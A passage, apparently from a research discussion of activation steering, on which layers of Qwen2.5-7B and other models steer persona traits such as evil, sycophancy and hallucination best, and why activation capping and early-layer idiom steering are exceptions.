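If the persona disappears in the third test, the later layers are necessary for a middle push to work, but a late push could still fail for other reasons. Repeating the test at several depths would show how much of the effect depends on later layers at each depth.

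### What the exceptions imply

Late activation capping is the clearest exception, and it rules out a strict version of the claim that late changes come too late. However, each model still has about ten layers after the last capped one, similar to the number after the best steering layers in Qwen2.5-7B. Capping also avoids some problems of an ordinary push because it acts at several layers and uses a minimum calibrated for each one. It is relevant to the selection explanation too, because it shows that a search that includes late layers can find good ones.

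Comparing traits that steer best at different layers of the same model helps test these explanations. In Qwen2.5-7B, the layer usually chosen is 20 for evil and sycophancy but 16 for hallucination. At a given depth, the residual stream's average length and the number of remaining layers are the same for all three traits, so neither can explain the difference alone. The network may form the direction for hallucination earlier, or that trait may need more computation afterwards. The difference may also come from the coarse search over layers, especially since Izawa and colleagues found that layer 19 worked best for hallucination when they steered through attention.

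For some behaviours outside persona research, steering works best at much earlier layers. In *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026), the median best layer was 3 or 4 in Llama 3.1 8B and 7 in Qwen3 4B. The steering vectors came from contrasts that the paper relates to memorization and reasoning. If these peaks are real, a direction can already be usable in an early layer, and later layers don't always undo it. But the differences between layers may be small, since even the worst layer in each sweep lowered accuracy by only 0.88 points on average. Chance could therefore decide which layer ranks first.
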